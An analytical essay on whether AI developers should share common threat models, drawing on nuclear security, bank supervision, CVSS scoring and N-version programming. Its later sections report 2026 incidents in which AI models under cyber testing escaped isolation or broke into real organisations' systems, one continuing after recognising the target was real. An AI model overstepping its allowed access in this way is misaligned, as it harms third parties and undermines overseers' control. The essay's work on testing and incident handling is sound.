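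In June the NRC proposed broader changes to its security rules, under a May 2025 executive order that told it to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and fuel storage, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) counters that the changes are meant to save reactor owners money and would make plants more vulnerable.

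When the commissioners voted in April to cut inspections, they didn't need to rewrite the public description of the attackers, which still included suicidal gunmen and truck bombs in mid-July. A regulator can thus demand less of operators without changing the adversary they must defend against. Anyone judging an AI equivalent would need to know who runs the tests, how often, and what happens after a failure.

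### Attackers who want to steal the model

An AI company guarding its model's weights is in a similar position to a reactor operator. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five levels. The lowest covers amateurs, the middle criminal syndicates and insiders, and the highest top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop attackers at the corresponding level.

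Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in the February 2025 version of its frontier safety framework. It recommended protection roughly in line with the second level for models that reached its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and the third or fourth level for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead listed the attackers itself. Its safeguards for models at its third safety level were meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

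Both companies decided which attackers they must stop, as a government does for an operator when it writes a design basis threat. But a government that excludes enemy states from an operator's duties accepts the job of dealing with them, while a company that excludes them from its own policy can't assign that job to anyone. RAND's levels form a scale but don't specify which level a developer must meet. A government could adopt the scale, set the required level, and commit to helping against attackers above it.

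### Attackers who want the model's help

The criminals in the hospital case don't need to steal anything, because they can open an account. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent. It proposes a common way to describe attackers by six attributes, each with several tiers that draw on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

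The table applies the six attributes to the hospital group and adds the closest items in the IAEA's list. The group's details are invented and given in words instead of Zhang's tiers.

| Zhang's attribute | Closest items in the IAEA's list | The hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Practical and computer skills | Can follow instructions but not build an intrusion tool |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knowledge of the target | Has never worked with hospital systems |
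| Organizational capacity | Numbers, planning skills, support structures | Five people who know each other |
| Operational infrastructure | Tools and transport | Rented servers and ready-made ransomware |
| Financial capacity | Sources and amounts of funding | $10,000 |
| Time horizon | Persistence | Three months |

Zhang wants developers to fill in such a profile before they test a model, as medical researchers publish their planned analysis before a trial. This would prevent a developer from finding that its model helps a group with six months to spare and then deciding that realistic criminals have only three. The profile would also help where companies use "low-skilled" to mean different people, because it separates general technical skill from knowledge of the particular field. A good programmer who knows no virology and a biologist who can't program are both novices in one area, but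 they need different help from a model.

Zhang writes mainly for developers that release their weights for anyone to download, since a wrong assumption about attackers is harder to correct after release. But Zhang acknowledges that the reasoning also applies to models kept on a company's own servers.

The taxonomy is not yet a design basis threat because, like the templates discussed earlier, it leaves each developer to choose its own entries. It also has no separate attribute for motive or inside help, both of which the IAEA includes. Motive may matter little for criminals who want money, but it would help distinguish them from a group that wants patients to die, which wouldn't stop after receiving a ransom. A government could combine the taxonomy with a design basis threat by fixing two or three profiles in Zhang's format and requiring every developer to test against them.

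### Where a reactor and an AI model differ

Inspectors at a nuclear power station know where attackers have to go, because the site is fixed and engineers can list the equipment that matters. An AI model can help with a ransomware attack, a virus or a forged bank letter, and attackers can choose any hospital, laboratory or bank. A plant can also fence off its vital area, but a developer that blocked every request useful to a group attacking hospitals would also block people who protect hospitals. For example, most people who ask how to move through a computer network are probably administrators or students.

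A less obvious difference is that an AI model changes the abilities of the person using it, and the developer is trying to measure that change. A reactor doesn't make its attackers more skilled, so the government can describe a team with explosives and military training whose abilities stay the same whatever the operator does. A standard adversary for AI misuse would have to describe the criminals' abilities before they get the new model's help. The government would also have to decide whether those criminals already use other companies' models, which is the earlier choice between a 5% and a 7% starting success rate.

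The description would also go out of date faster. The IAEA suggests reviewing a threat every 12 to 18 months, which would be too slow for AI's cyber abilities if they keep growing at the pace described earlier. The IAEA's partial answer is to agree in advance on higher alert levels and the extra measures operators must take at each one. An AI regulator could decide now what developers must do if a freely downloadable model can complete the hospital attack by itself, so it wouldn't have to wait for the next review to respond.

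The analogy is weakest when the model itself is the source of harm. The design basis threat includes insiders, and a misaligned model with access to a company's computers resembles a disloyal employee. American plants can treat background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations as reducing the risk from employees, because regulators have long experience of what makes people unreliable. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems. A model also can't be described by its funding, weapons and willingness to die, and its skills may change with every new version. If a government specified a fixed set of abilities for the insider and the real model exceeded them, a developer could pass the test and still be unable to contain its own system.

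AI tests are easier to repeat than nuclear exercises. A mock attack on a power station takes weeks of preparation and a trained team, so the NRC could run only a few. An evaluator can run the automated parts of a simulated network attack many times, changing the attackers' tools, budget and number of accounts between runs. It could test every developer against the official adversary, then strengthen the attackers until the safeguards failed. These further tests would distinguish a developer whose safeguards failed as soon as a sixth criminal joined the group from one whose safeguards held against fifty, even though both had passed the official test.

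## Do common threat models make developers comparable and reduce duplicated work?

Developers' test results are comparable only if they share the scenario, the adversary, the baseline and the scoring rule, which defines what counts as success and how a test result becomes a number. Otherwise, a difference between two results could come from the test setup rather than from the models and their safeguards. For example, a government could give every developer the same description of attackers who target hospitals, but the companies might still choose different hospitals, use different baseline years, or disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

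### What happens when only one of the four is common

Suppose two companies have identical models. Company A uses the invented figures from earlier, in which the model raises the $10,000 group's success rate from 5% with older tools to 8%, adding $60 million of harm a year. Company A assumes an ordinary hospital network and counts an attack as successful when the group locks the records.

Company B makes a different choice wherever the two companies haven't agreed:

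- Its scenario is a well-defended hospital network, which halves every success rate.
- Its adversary is a group with $50,000, which succeeds in 6% of attempts with older tools, 10% with existing AI models and 12% with the new one.
- Its baseline is existing AI models, with which the poorer group succeeds in 7% of attempts.
- Its scoring rule counts only attacks in which the hospital pays, which is half of them.

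| The only common element | Rise in success rate at Company B | Added harm at Company A | Added harm at Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1 point | $60 million | $20 million |
| Adversary | 0.25 points | $60 million | $5 million |
| Baseline | 1.5 points | $60 million | $30 million |
| Scoring rule | 1 point | $60 million | $20 million |

A reader would think Company B's model was much safer, although it is the same model. Matching results can also mislead. If the companies shared the baseline and the scoring rule but not the scenario or adversary, both would report $60 million, but only because Company B's richer attackers happened to offset its better-defended hospital.

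### What 32 banks made of the same borrowers

Bank supervisors have tested how closely assessors agree when they assess the same cases. For the Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), they sent 32 large banks in 13 jurisdictions the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported its estimate of each borrower's likelihood of default, and many also estimated what share of the loan they would then lose. Banks answered only for borrowers to which they had some exposure, so that the answers would match the estimates they used in practice.

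The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. To show the effect on capital, the Basel Committee assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's estimates with the median of all the banks. One bank's ratio fell to 7.8% and another's rose to 11.8%, while 22 of the 32 stayed within one percentage point of 10%. These figures are only illustrative because they assume that the borrowers on the list were typical of each bank's lending to governments, banks and companies.

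The Committee also calculated that, for loans to governments, using a common default probability alone would reduce the spread in the banks' risk weights by almost half, while using a common loss estimate alone would reduce it by about 70%. AI regulators could do a similar calculation to decide whether to standardise the adversary or the baseline first.

Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had little data on such defaults and often relied on expert judgement. AI developers, who have even less data on hospital attacks, would probably also agree more on how dangers rank than on their size. The ranking would be enough to decide which scenario to work on first, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether a model exceeded a $30 million limit.

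Disagreements between developers would also be harder to detect than those between the banks, because each developer assesses its own model. The banks assessed the same borrowers, so differences in their estimates revealed differences in method. An equivalent test would require several developers to assess the same model, such as one that anyone can download.

### How consistently do people apply a scoring rule?

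The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework resembles CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, and CVSS users often disagree on scores. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity band, such as "medium" or "high". *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey in which 196 CVSS users each rated four flaws.

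One of the eight questions asks whether an attack can affect resources beyond the vulnerable component. Wunder and colleagues compared users' answers to this question for five flaws. For each flaw, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other. Agreement was below 0.1 for every flaw, on a scale where 1 means full agreement.

Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen before. Of these users, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

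These numbers probably overstate the usual disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had described as difficult. But the flaws were common types, and most users said they often rated similar ones. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Users who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. The guidance on hard cases was also spread over three documents.

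A common threat-model form could avoid this problem by putting a worked example next to each question. For instance, the one next to "Does the model provide significant uplift?" could show whether a rise from 5% to 8% counts. The form's writers could also check whether people still give the same answers a few months later, before a regulator relies on those answers.

### When AI institutes test the same model

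Government AI institutes have found that they can get different results for the same model even on a grade-school maths test. In a 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's institute initially measured 89.9% accuracy, while the American one measured 96.4%. The institutes compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's result was 96.2%.

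On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. The American institute spent more time on its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in its test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. If the test had measured help with ransomware, the model would have looked most dangerous in the American results. Developers therefore need to agree on how they run a test as well as on the four elements in the hospital example.

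A later exercise suggests that some of these details matter less than the choice of tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), British, Australian and EU evaluators gave two models 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks. They varied the models' instructions, tools and output randomness. Most of these changes had little effect on success, though more randomness lowered one model's success rate. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. This supports agreeing on the scenario before debating settings, but the exercise covered only two models, and both did so badly on the harder benchmark that better settings may have had little chance to help.

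Scoring was a larger problem in another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI models judged whether other AI systems had behaved safely, and people checked their verdicts. The models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were more lenient in most languages. Two developers could therefore get different results from the same written scoring rule if one used an AI judge and the other used people.

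The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in 2026. Under this guidance, evaluators should always score answers in a comparable way, but they need to give models identical instructions only if their purpose requires it. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do may have to adapt the instructions to that model, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

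For the hospital test, this might mean giving each developer the same number of expert hours to prepare its model, instead of the same prompt. That extends the guidance, which doesn't cover studies of how much a model helps people. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results and refers evaluators elsewhere for the problems specific to testing AI agents. A test of whether amateurs break into a simulated hospital network more often with a model would need guidance on the first two topics, and on testing agents if the model operated tools for the amateurs. Network members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

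### What developers would gain by copying each other

Developers could also pool the provisions they have already written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on Campos and colleagues' proposals. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%.

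| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every leading practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Copying would help most with governance, which has little to do with threat models. Most threat modelling falls under the last two rows, where even the best practices leave large gaps. Meta scored highest for modelling risks, at 41%, followed by xAI, at 31%. Stelling and colleagues rate xAI's five-step account of how somebody might make a biological or chemical weapon as the leading practice. None of the twelve companies published probabilities or severities for its risk models, and none scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk not yet listed. A collection of existing frameworks would therefore contain some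 useful scenarios but almost no numbers, and no method for finding risks that all twelve had missed.

Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good, so the 54% doesn't measure safety. A company could earn credit for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. They couldn't check whether companies kept their promises either. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The best provisions might also not work together, for example if a company combined a threshold that assumes a fixed baseline with a safeguard rule that assumes a moving one.

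Companies have since replaced some of the scored documents. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in 2026. They did the work at SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

### How much work could developers save?

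The joint tests show how organisations can divide the work. The 2025 exercise covered fraud, leaks and hacking, and its fraud and leaks part used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. Singapore ran most of the tests in that part, France and Kenya contributed tasks, and several institutes translated material into their own languages and checked the results. A single institute would have struggled to find enough fluent evaluators.

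Outsiders must do extra work when developers' documents don't match. Stelling and colleagues read just over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores and suggest improvements. Assessing frameworks written to a common template would still require judgement, but outsiders would spend less time finding out where each company had set its threshold and what it meant by "severe".

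These examples don't measure how many hours a shared threat model would save developers. The saving depends on how much of the work is the same for everyone and how much time companies spend agreeing on it. If *n* companies would each spend *S* hours on the common part, and sharing costs each of them *C* hours of coordination, the saving is

(*n* − 1) × *S* − *n* × *C*.

Suppose the common part of the hospital threat model takes 400 expert hours, including interviews with hospital staff and a review of past attacks. If six companies share it and each spends 50 hours on coordination, they save 5 × 400 − 6 × 50 = 1,700 hours in total. If legal reviews and disagreements raise coordination to 350 hours each, sharing takes 100 hours more in total than working separately. Either way, each company still has to test its own model and safeguards. The hours are invented, but the example shows that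 sharing a scenario saves much only if it takes many hours to write or is useful to many companies.

Some repeated work is also useful. The three institutes found the error in the maths results because they had all run the same test. If they had left it to Singapore, they might have accepted the 89.9% result. Developers could share the research on hospitals and attackers but still have two teams run the most important tests separately.

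Small developers would probably gain the most from shared threat models. A large company can pay specialists in virology, hospital security and terrorism, and may have employees who can read classified assessments. A company with 50 employees may have none of these. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because studies of them often lacked clear threat models. A good shared threat model would give such a company something to test against, and would make it harder to justify leaving out a risk for this reason.

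Large developers would save a smaller share of their costs and might have to explain their methods to competitors. They could still benefit if a common threat model prevented a small company from making a weak release that would help attackers or lead to stricter rules for everyone. A finished scenario would also let outside evaluators spend more of their time on testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that these evaluators often have limited resources.

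### Would comparable reports lead to rankings and gaming?

A developer might object that newspapers would use comparable reports to rank companies, and that companies would then work on their ranking instead of their safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that public scores may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. A ranking could also favor companies that test less carefully. For example, one company might spend months getting the best performance out of its model and find $120 million of added harm, while another does a quick test and finds $60 million.

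Rankings of developers already exist, and their results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the different order to their focus on written commitments, since other assessments also count things like safety research. People could still publish rankings if threat models stayed in incompatible formats, but readers would find it harder to tell whether a company's position reflected its models or how someone had scored its documents.

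Keeping the test questions private, as suggested earlier for an AI stress test, would reduce gaming. The network also recommends it to guard against models having trained on the answers. If a single outside evaluator prepared every model equally, developers could not gain an advantage by putting less effort into preparing their own, though the evaluator may know less than the developer about how to get the best from a particular model.

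Bank supervisors used their comparison to decide which questions to ask. They published the results without identifying the banks and visited 12 of them to find out why their estimates differed. They found that staff at several banks with unusual estimates had applied data on medium-sized companies to very large ones. The Basel Committee warned that an unusual estimate isn't necessarily wrong. If five developers each reported $60 million and a sixth reported $20 million, an AI regulator could start by asking the sixth which hospital, attackers and baseline it had used.

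## Do common threat models give every developer the same blind spots?

A shared blind spot is a path to harm that several developers miss for the same reason. If five companies share one threat model, they all miss whatever its writers forgot, whereas if each company wrote its own, one might think of a path that the other four forgot. How much danger sharing adds depends on whether one developer that spots the path can prevent the harm, and on whether developers who work separately make different mistakes.

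### One careless developer or one warning

Suppose criminals could attack a software supplier that hundreds of hospitals share. Five developers each write their own threat model, and each has a 30% chance of missing this path. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 0.2% chance that all five miss it (0.3^5) and about an 83% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.7^5).

Now suppose the five companies pool their experts and write a better threat model that has only a 10% chance of missing the path (the percentages are invented). Because they all use it, either all five miss the path or none does.

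| | Five separate threat models | One better common model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer misses the path | 83% | 10% |
| All five miss it | 0.2% | 10% |

Criminals who can open an account with any of the five companies can do harm if even one company doesn't guard against attacks on suppliers. Sharing a threat model reduces that risk from 83% to 10%.

Sharing a threat model hurts if one developer that noticed the path would have warned the other four. All five miss the path in about one case in 400 with separate threat models, compared with one case in ten with the common model. Separate models only have this advantage if the warning reaches the other developers and they act on it.

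### How a better tool can make a group do worse

A shared tool can cause losses even when nothing unusual goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. If both use the algorithm, their lists are identical, so the second firm gets the candidate ranked second.

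In an invented example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. A firm's own ranking puts her first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm puts her first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%. If both firms rank for themselves, one of them hires her 81% of the time, because the second firm judges her independently if the first passes her over. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her only if it ranks her in the top two, which happens 80% of the time. But each firm improves its own chances of hiring her by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it and end up slightly worse off than if both had ranked for themselves.

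Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen no matter how good the firms' own rankings are, if the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. The loss may be small, as it is here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no sign of a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it does not settle the question for other models of monoculture.

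The result applies only partly to threat models, because five developers can all guard against the same attack, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. The closest parallel is in deciding what to research. If two developers each have the resources to investigate only one new threat, and both choose from the same ranked list, the list's mistakes affect both choices. This is a reason for developers to use their own judgement about what to investigate next, but not to reject a shared description of the criminals who attack hospitals.

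### Do people who work separately make separate mistakes?

Software engineers faced this question when they designed systems that must not fail. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This improves reliability most if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

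Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

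Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases. At least three programs failed in more than half of these cases, and eight failed together in two of them.

The students' backgrounds don't seem to explain this. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of similar software also made several of the mistakes that others made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree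 case.

Threat modellers can make the same kind of mistake by covering attacks on a hospital but forgetting its supplier. But they have no trusted program to check their answers against, so an attack path that everyone missed may go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said it didn't show that multiple versions were useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that versions fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare, as they do in the most critical systems. Catastrophes involving AI should also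 be rare, so developers can't learn from experience whether their threat models would fail together.

### How many common mistakes would make sharing worthwhile?

Engineers have the same problem with machines. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected a component and both of its spares. Reliability engineers often describe such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, and the rest are independent.

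In the supplier example, each developer's chance of missing the path is *p* = 0.3. With probability β*p*, a common cause makes all five miss it. Otherwise, each developer misses it independently with probability

*q* = (1 − β)*p* / (1 − β*p*),

which keeps each developer's overall chance at 30%. The chance that all five miss it is

β*p* + (1 − β*p*) × *q*^5.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All five miss the path | At least one misses it |
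|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 83% |
| 10% | 3% | 81% |
| 33% | 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 15% | 68% |
| One common model instead | 10% | 10% |

If more than about a third of the misses have a common cause, the common model is better on both measures, so separate threat models would not give developers a better chance of a warning. Below a third, developers face the trade-off in the first table.

This result assumes that the common model is much better than the separate ones. If the common model had a 25% chance of missing the path instead of 10%, β would have to exceed about 83% for sharing to be better on both measures. A hastily written common model could therefore be worse than five mediocre separate ones, at least when a warning would have helped.

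### How independent are developers' threat models now?

Nobody knows the value of β for AI developers, but there are several reasons to think it is well above zero. OpenAI took its four risk categories from the EU's code of practice, and the Forum's members all ask whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. They can also use the same virology test, RAND security levels and METR template, and they hire some of the same contractors. Stelling and colleagues found that these developers are also weak at looking for kinds of risk not yet listed, so they would probably struggle to find the paths that a common model might miss.

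Developers' documents differ a lot, even on whether to have a threshold for cyberattacks at all, but this is little evidence that one developer would notice a path to harm that another had never considered. Most of the differences concern how seriously to take risks that everyone already knows about. For example, two developers who disagree about the threshold for a ransomware attack have both thought of ransomware.

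Agreement doesn't prove copying either. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, describes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get at a company's data. It reports that its partners and its own threat modellers had both identified this as an important risk. They might have influenced each other, or the risk might just be obvious. Either way, the companies chose a sensible scenario and still missed a danger in how Irregular tested it.

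### What happened during testing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. More disclosures followed, and the incidents had at least three different causes.

| Where the tests ran | Developers whose models were involved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
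| OpenAI's own environment | OpenAI | The models broke out of isolation |
| Irregular's environments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | Models had internet access that the developers thought was off |
| UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks | OpenAI and one other developer | Models had internet access on purpose, without clear rules for using it |

The Irregular case is the most relevant to shared blind spots. In its main incident, a fictional company in a test had the same name as a real website, and some models attacked the real site as though it were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case in early August. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports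 that Meta did too. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

Irregular told reporters that the four companies' breaches were all part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin points out that one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what AI can do. A reader who followed the announcements over seven weeks could easily have mistaken one failure for four.

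The number of incidents is still uncertain. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents each came from a different fictional scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that Irregular didn't give a total. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against grouping the Irregular and Hugging Face cases together, because one involved a configuration mistake and the other a real escape.

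No one has shown that standardised threat models caused any of this. The developers had different frameworks but used the same supplier. The Irregular case therefore shows that companies with separate frameworks can still fail together, which is what a high β means. It doesn't show what β is for their threat models, because the fault was in a test environment rather than a threat model.

### What the frameworks had covered

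The frameworks compared earlier mostly deal with people who misuse a model and with AI systems that cause harm themselves. In the Irregular incidents, the models were doing a task their testers had set, under a false belief about where they were. Nobody was misusing them, and Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. "Loss of control" is the closest of the listed risk categories, but a developer that used it to look for models that scheme or resist shutdown might never have asked whether a contractor's test network was really closed.

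Anthropic's diagnosis of its own incidents supports this. The company writes that a test environment containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk" and that developers need to change how they model such threats. It classifies the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which trained the models, and some details in its account point towards an alignment failure instead. One of its models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, while a newer one stopped.

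The incidents also show that one developer's warning can help another find a different problem. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 described a different failure from the one Anthropic found, but it prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its past tests two days later. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs, found all three incidents by the following day, and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular told OpenAI about its own case on July 29. Some of the breaches were then about three months old, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed them.

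### The common guidance that followed

On October 16, 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term. It was partly a response to the summer's incidents, but according to ExecutiveGov, it also built on a workshop in May and carried out a recommendation from the White House's 2025 AI plan.

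The practices give developers some common vocabulary. According to an analysis in The National Law Review, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Irregular cases probably qualify as control incidents, since the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness created by human error.

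Developers should assess risks before a training run or test, limit agents' network access, and bring in independent auditors. After an incident, they should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with AI models from a different family than the model involved, because a model from the same family may make the same mistakes.

Common guidance can have blind spots too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that the document neglects the organisations that agents break into. It also objects that the agencies don't count it as a control incident when an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because they treat those actions as instructed. The agencies could reply that other guidance covers attacks on AI systems. But if every developer based its monitoring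 on this definition, they might all pay less attention to the same kind of event.

### Remedy 1: a common core with each developer's own additions

Developers could share most scenarios and each add a few of their own. Suppose the common model misses the supplier path 10% of the time, and when it does, each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of finding the path through its own extra work. The probability that nobody finds it falls to 0.1 × 0.8^5, or about 3%. But at least one developer would still miss it almost 10% of the time unless they shared their findings, so developers need to add what they find to the common model.

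American banks have used both common scenarios and their own, so the arrangement is practical, but their experience doesn't show how many omissions it catches. Knight and Leveson's results suggest caution, because developers may overlook a path for the same reason that the people who wrote the core did. Each developer should probably base its additions on something only it knows, such as how its customers connect the model to other software or which contractors test it.

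Requiring each company to add its own scenario creates extra work, and outsiders can't compare the results of scenarios that only one company uses. A company could also meet the requirement with a trivial scenario. A reviewer could check for this by asking what the company must test for the new scenario that it doesn't already test for the common ones.

### Remedy 2: separate drafts before comparison

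The five developers could instead write their threat models separately, then exchange them and adopt everything useful. In the original example, all five would miss the supplier path only 0.2% of the time, compared with 10% for the common model. But if a third of the misses had a common cause, the figure would be 10% again, and the developers would have gained nothing from the additional drafts.

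Knight and Leveson therefore advise against relying on chance to produce variety. They note that hardware designers look for common ways to fail and deliberately design around them. For a threat model, one team could start with hundreds of hospitals losing their records, another with a new ability of the AI model, and a third with everyone who has access to the AI model, including contractors. The teams would then be less likely to miss the same threats.

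The materials teams receive beforehand also matter. Knight and Leveson note that in an earlier experiment, one person wrote three versions of the requirements in different specification languages, so the versions were independent only in their wording. A common threat-model template could have a similar effect if it included a finished ransomware scenario. Teams should probably get the headings first and the examples after they write a draft.

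This remedy is expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that *N* versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one. At the invented figure of 400 expert hours used earlier for the hospital threat model, five drafts would take 2,000 hours, plus the time to compare them. Language models could make drafting much cheaper, as they have for programs, but if all five teams asked the same model for ideas, they would introduce a new common cause of blind spots. Developers could limit the work by reserving separate drafts for the most severe harms, or by asking each team to spend two days listing paths before anyone writes a full scenario.

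### Remedy 3: scenarios from outside challengers

A hospital administrator or an insurer might think of the shared supplier immediately, because both deal with suppliers every week. People outside AI companies also have less reason to avoid scenarios that would delay a release. The October practices recommend independent auditors, though mainly to check controls and monitoring. Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions. An internal team costs less than hiring outsiders, but its members will probably share some of their colleagues' assumptions.

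The 2026 incidents are a warning against trusting outsiders too much. Models got beyond the intended limits in tests run by two outside testers, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top AI companies trust to test their leading systems. If every developer hired the same challenger, they would replace one common author with another. They could instead rotate challengers, or require that no firm review more than two of the five companies.

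Challengers also need time and access. A hospital administrator doesn't know what a model can do, and a developer may not want to explain the weaknesses of an unreleased one. Many of the suggested scenarios will be implausible, and somebody has to sort through them. If the developer does this, it can reject the same inconvenient scenarios it would have left out anyway. It would be better for the developer to answer each scenario in writing and for somebody else to keep the list.

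### Remedy 4: expiry dates

An expiry date makes someone recheck an assumption, and Irregular's experience shows why this could help. When Irregular designed its test, it checked the fictional company's name and believed that no real company used it. The check missed an existing website, but Irregular notes that a harmless name can also become a real target later if a new website uses it. It now plans to recheck tests before every run.

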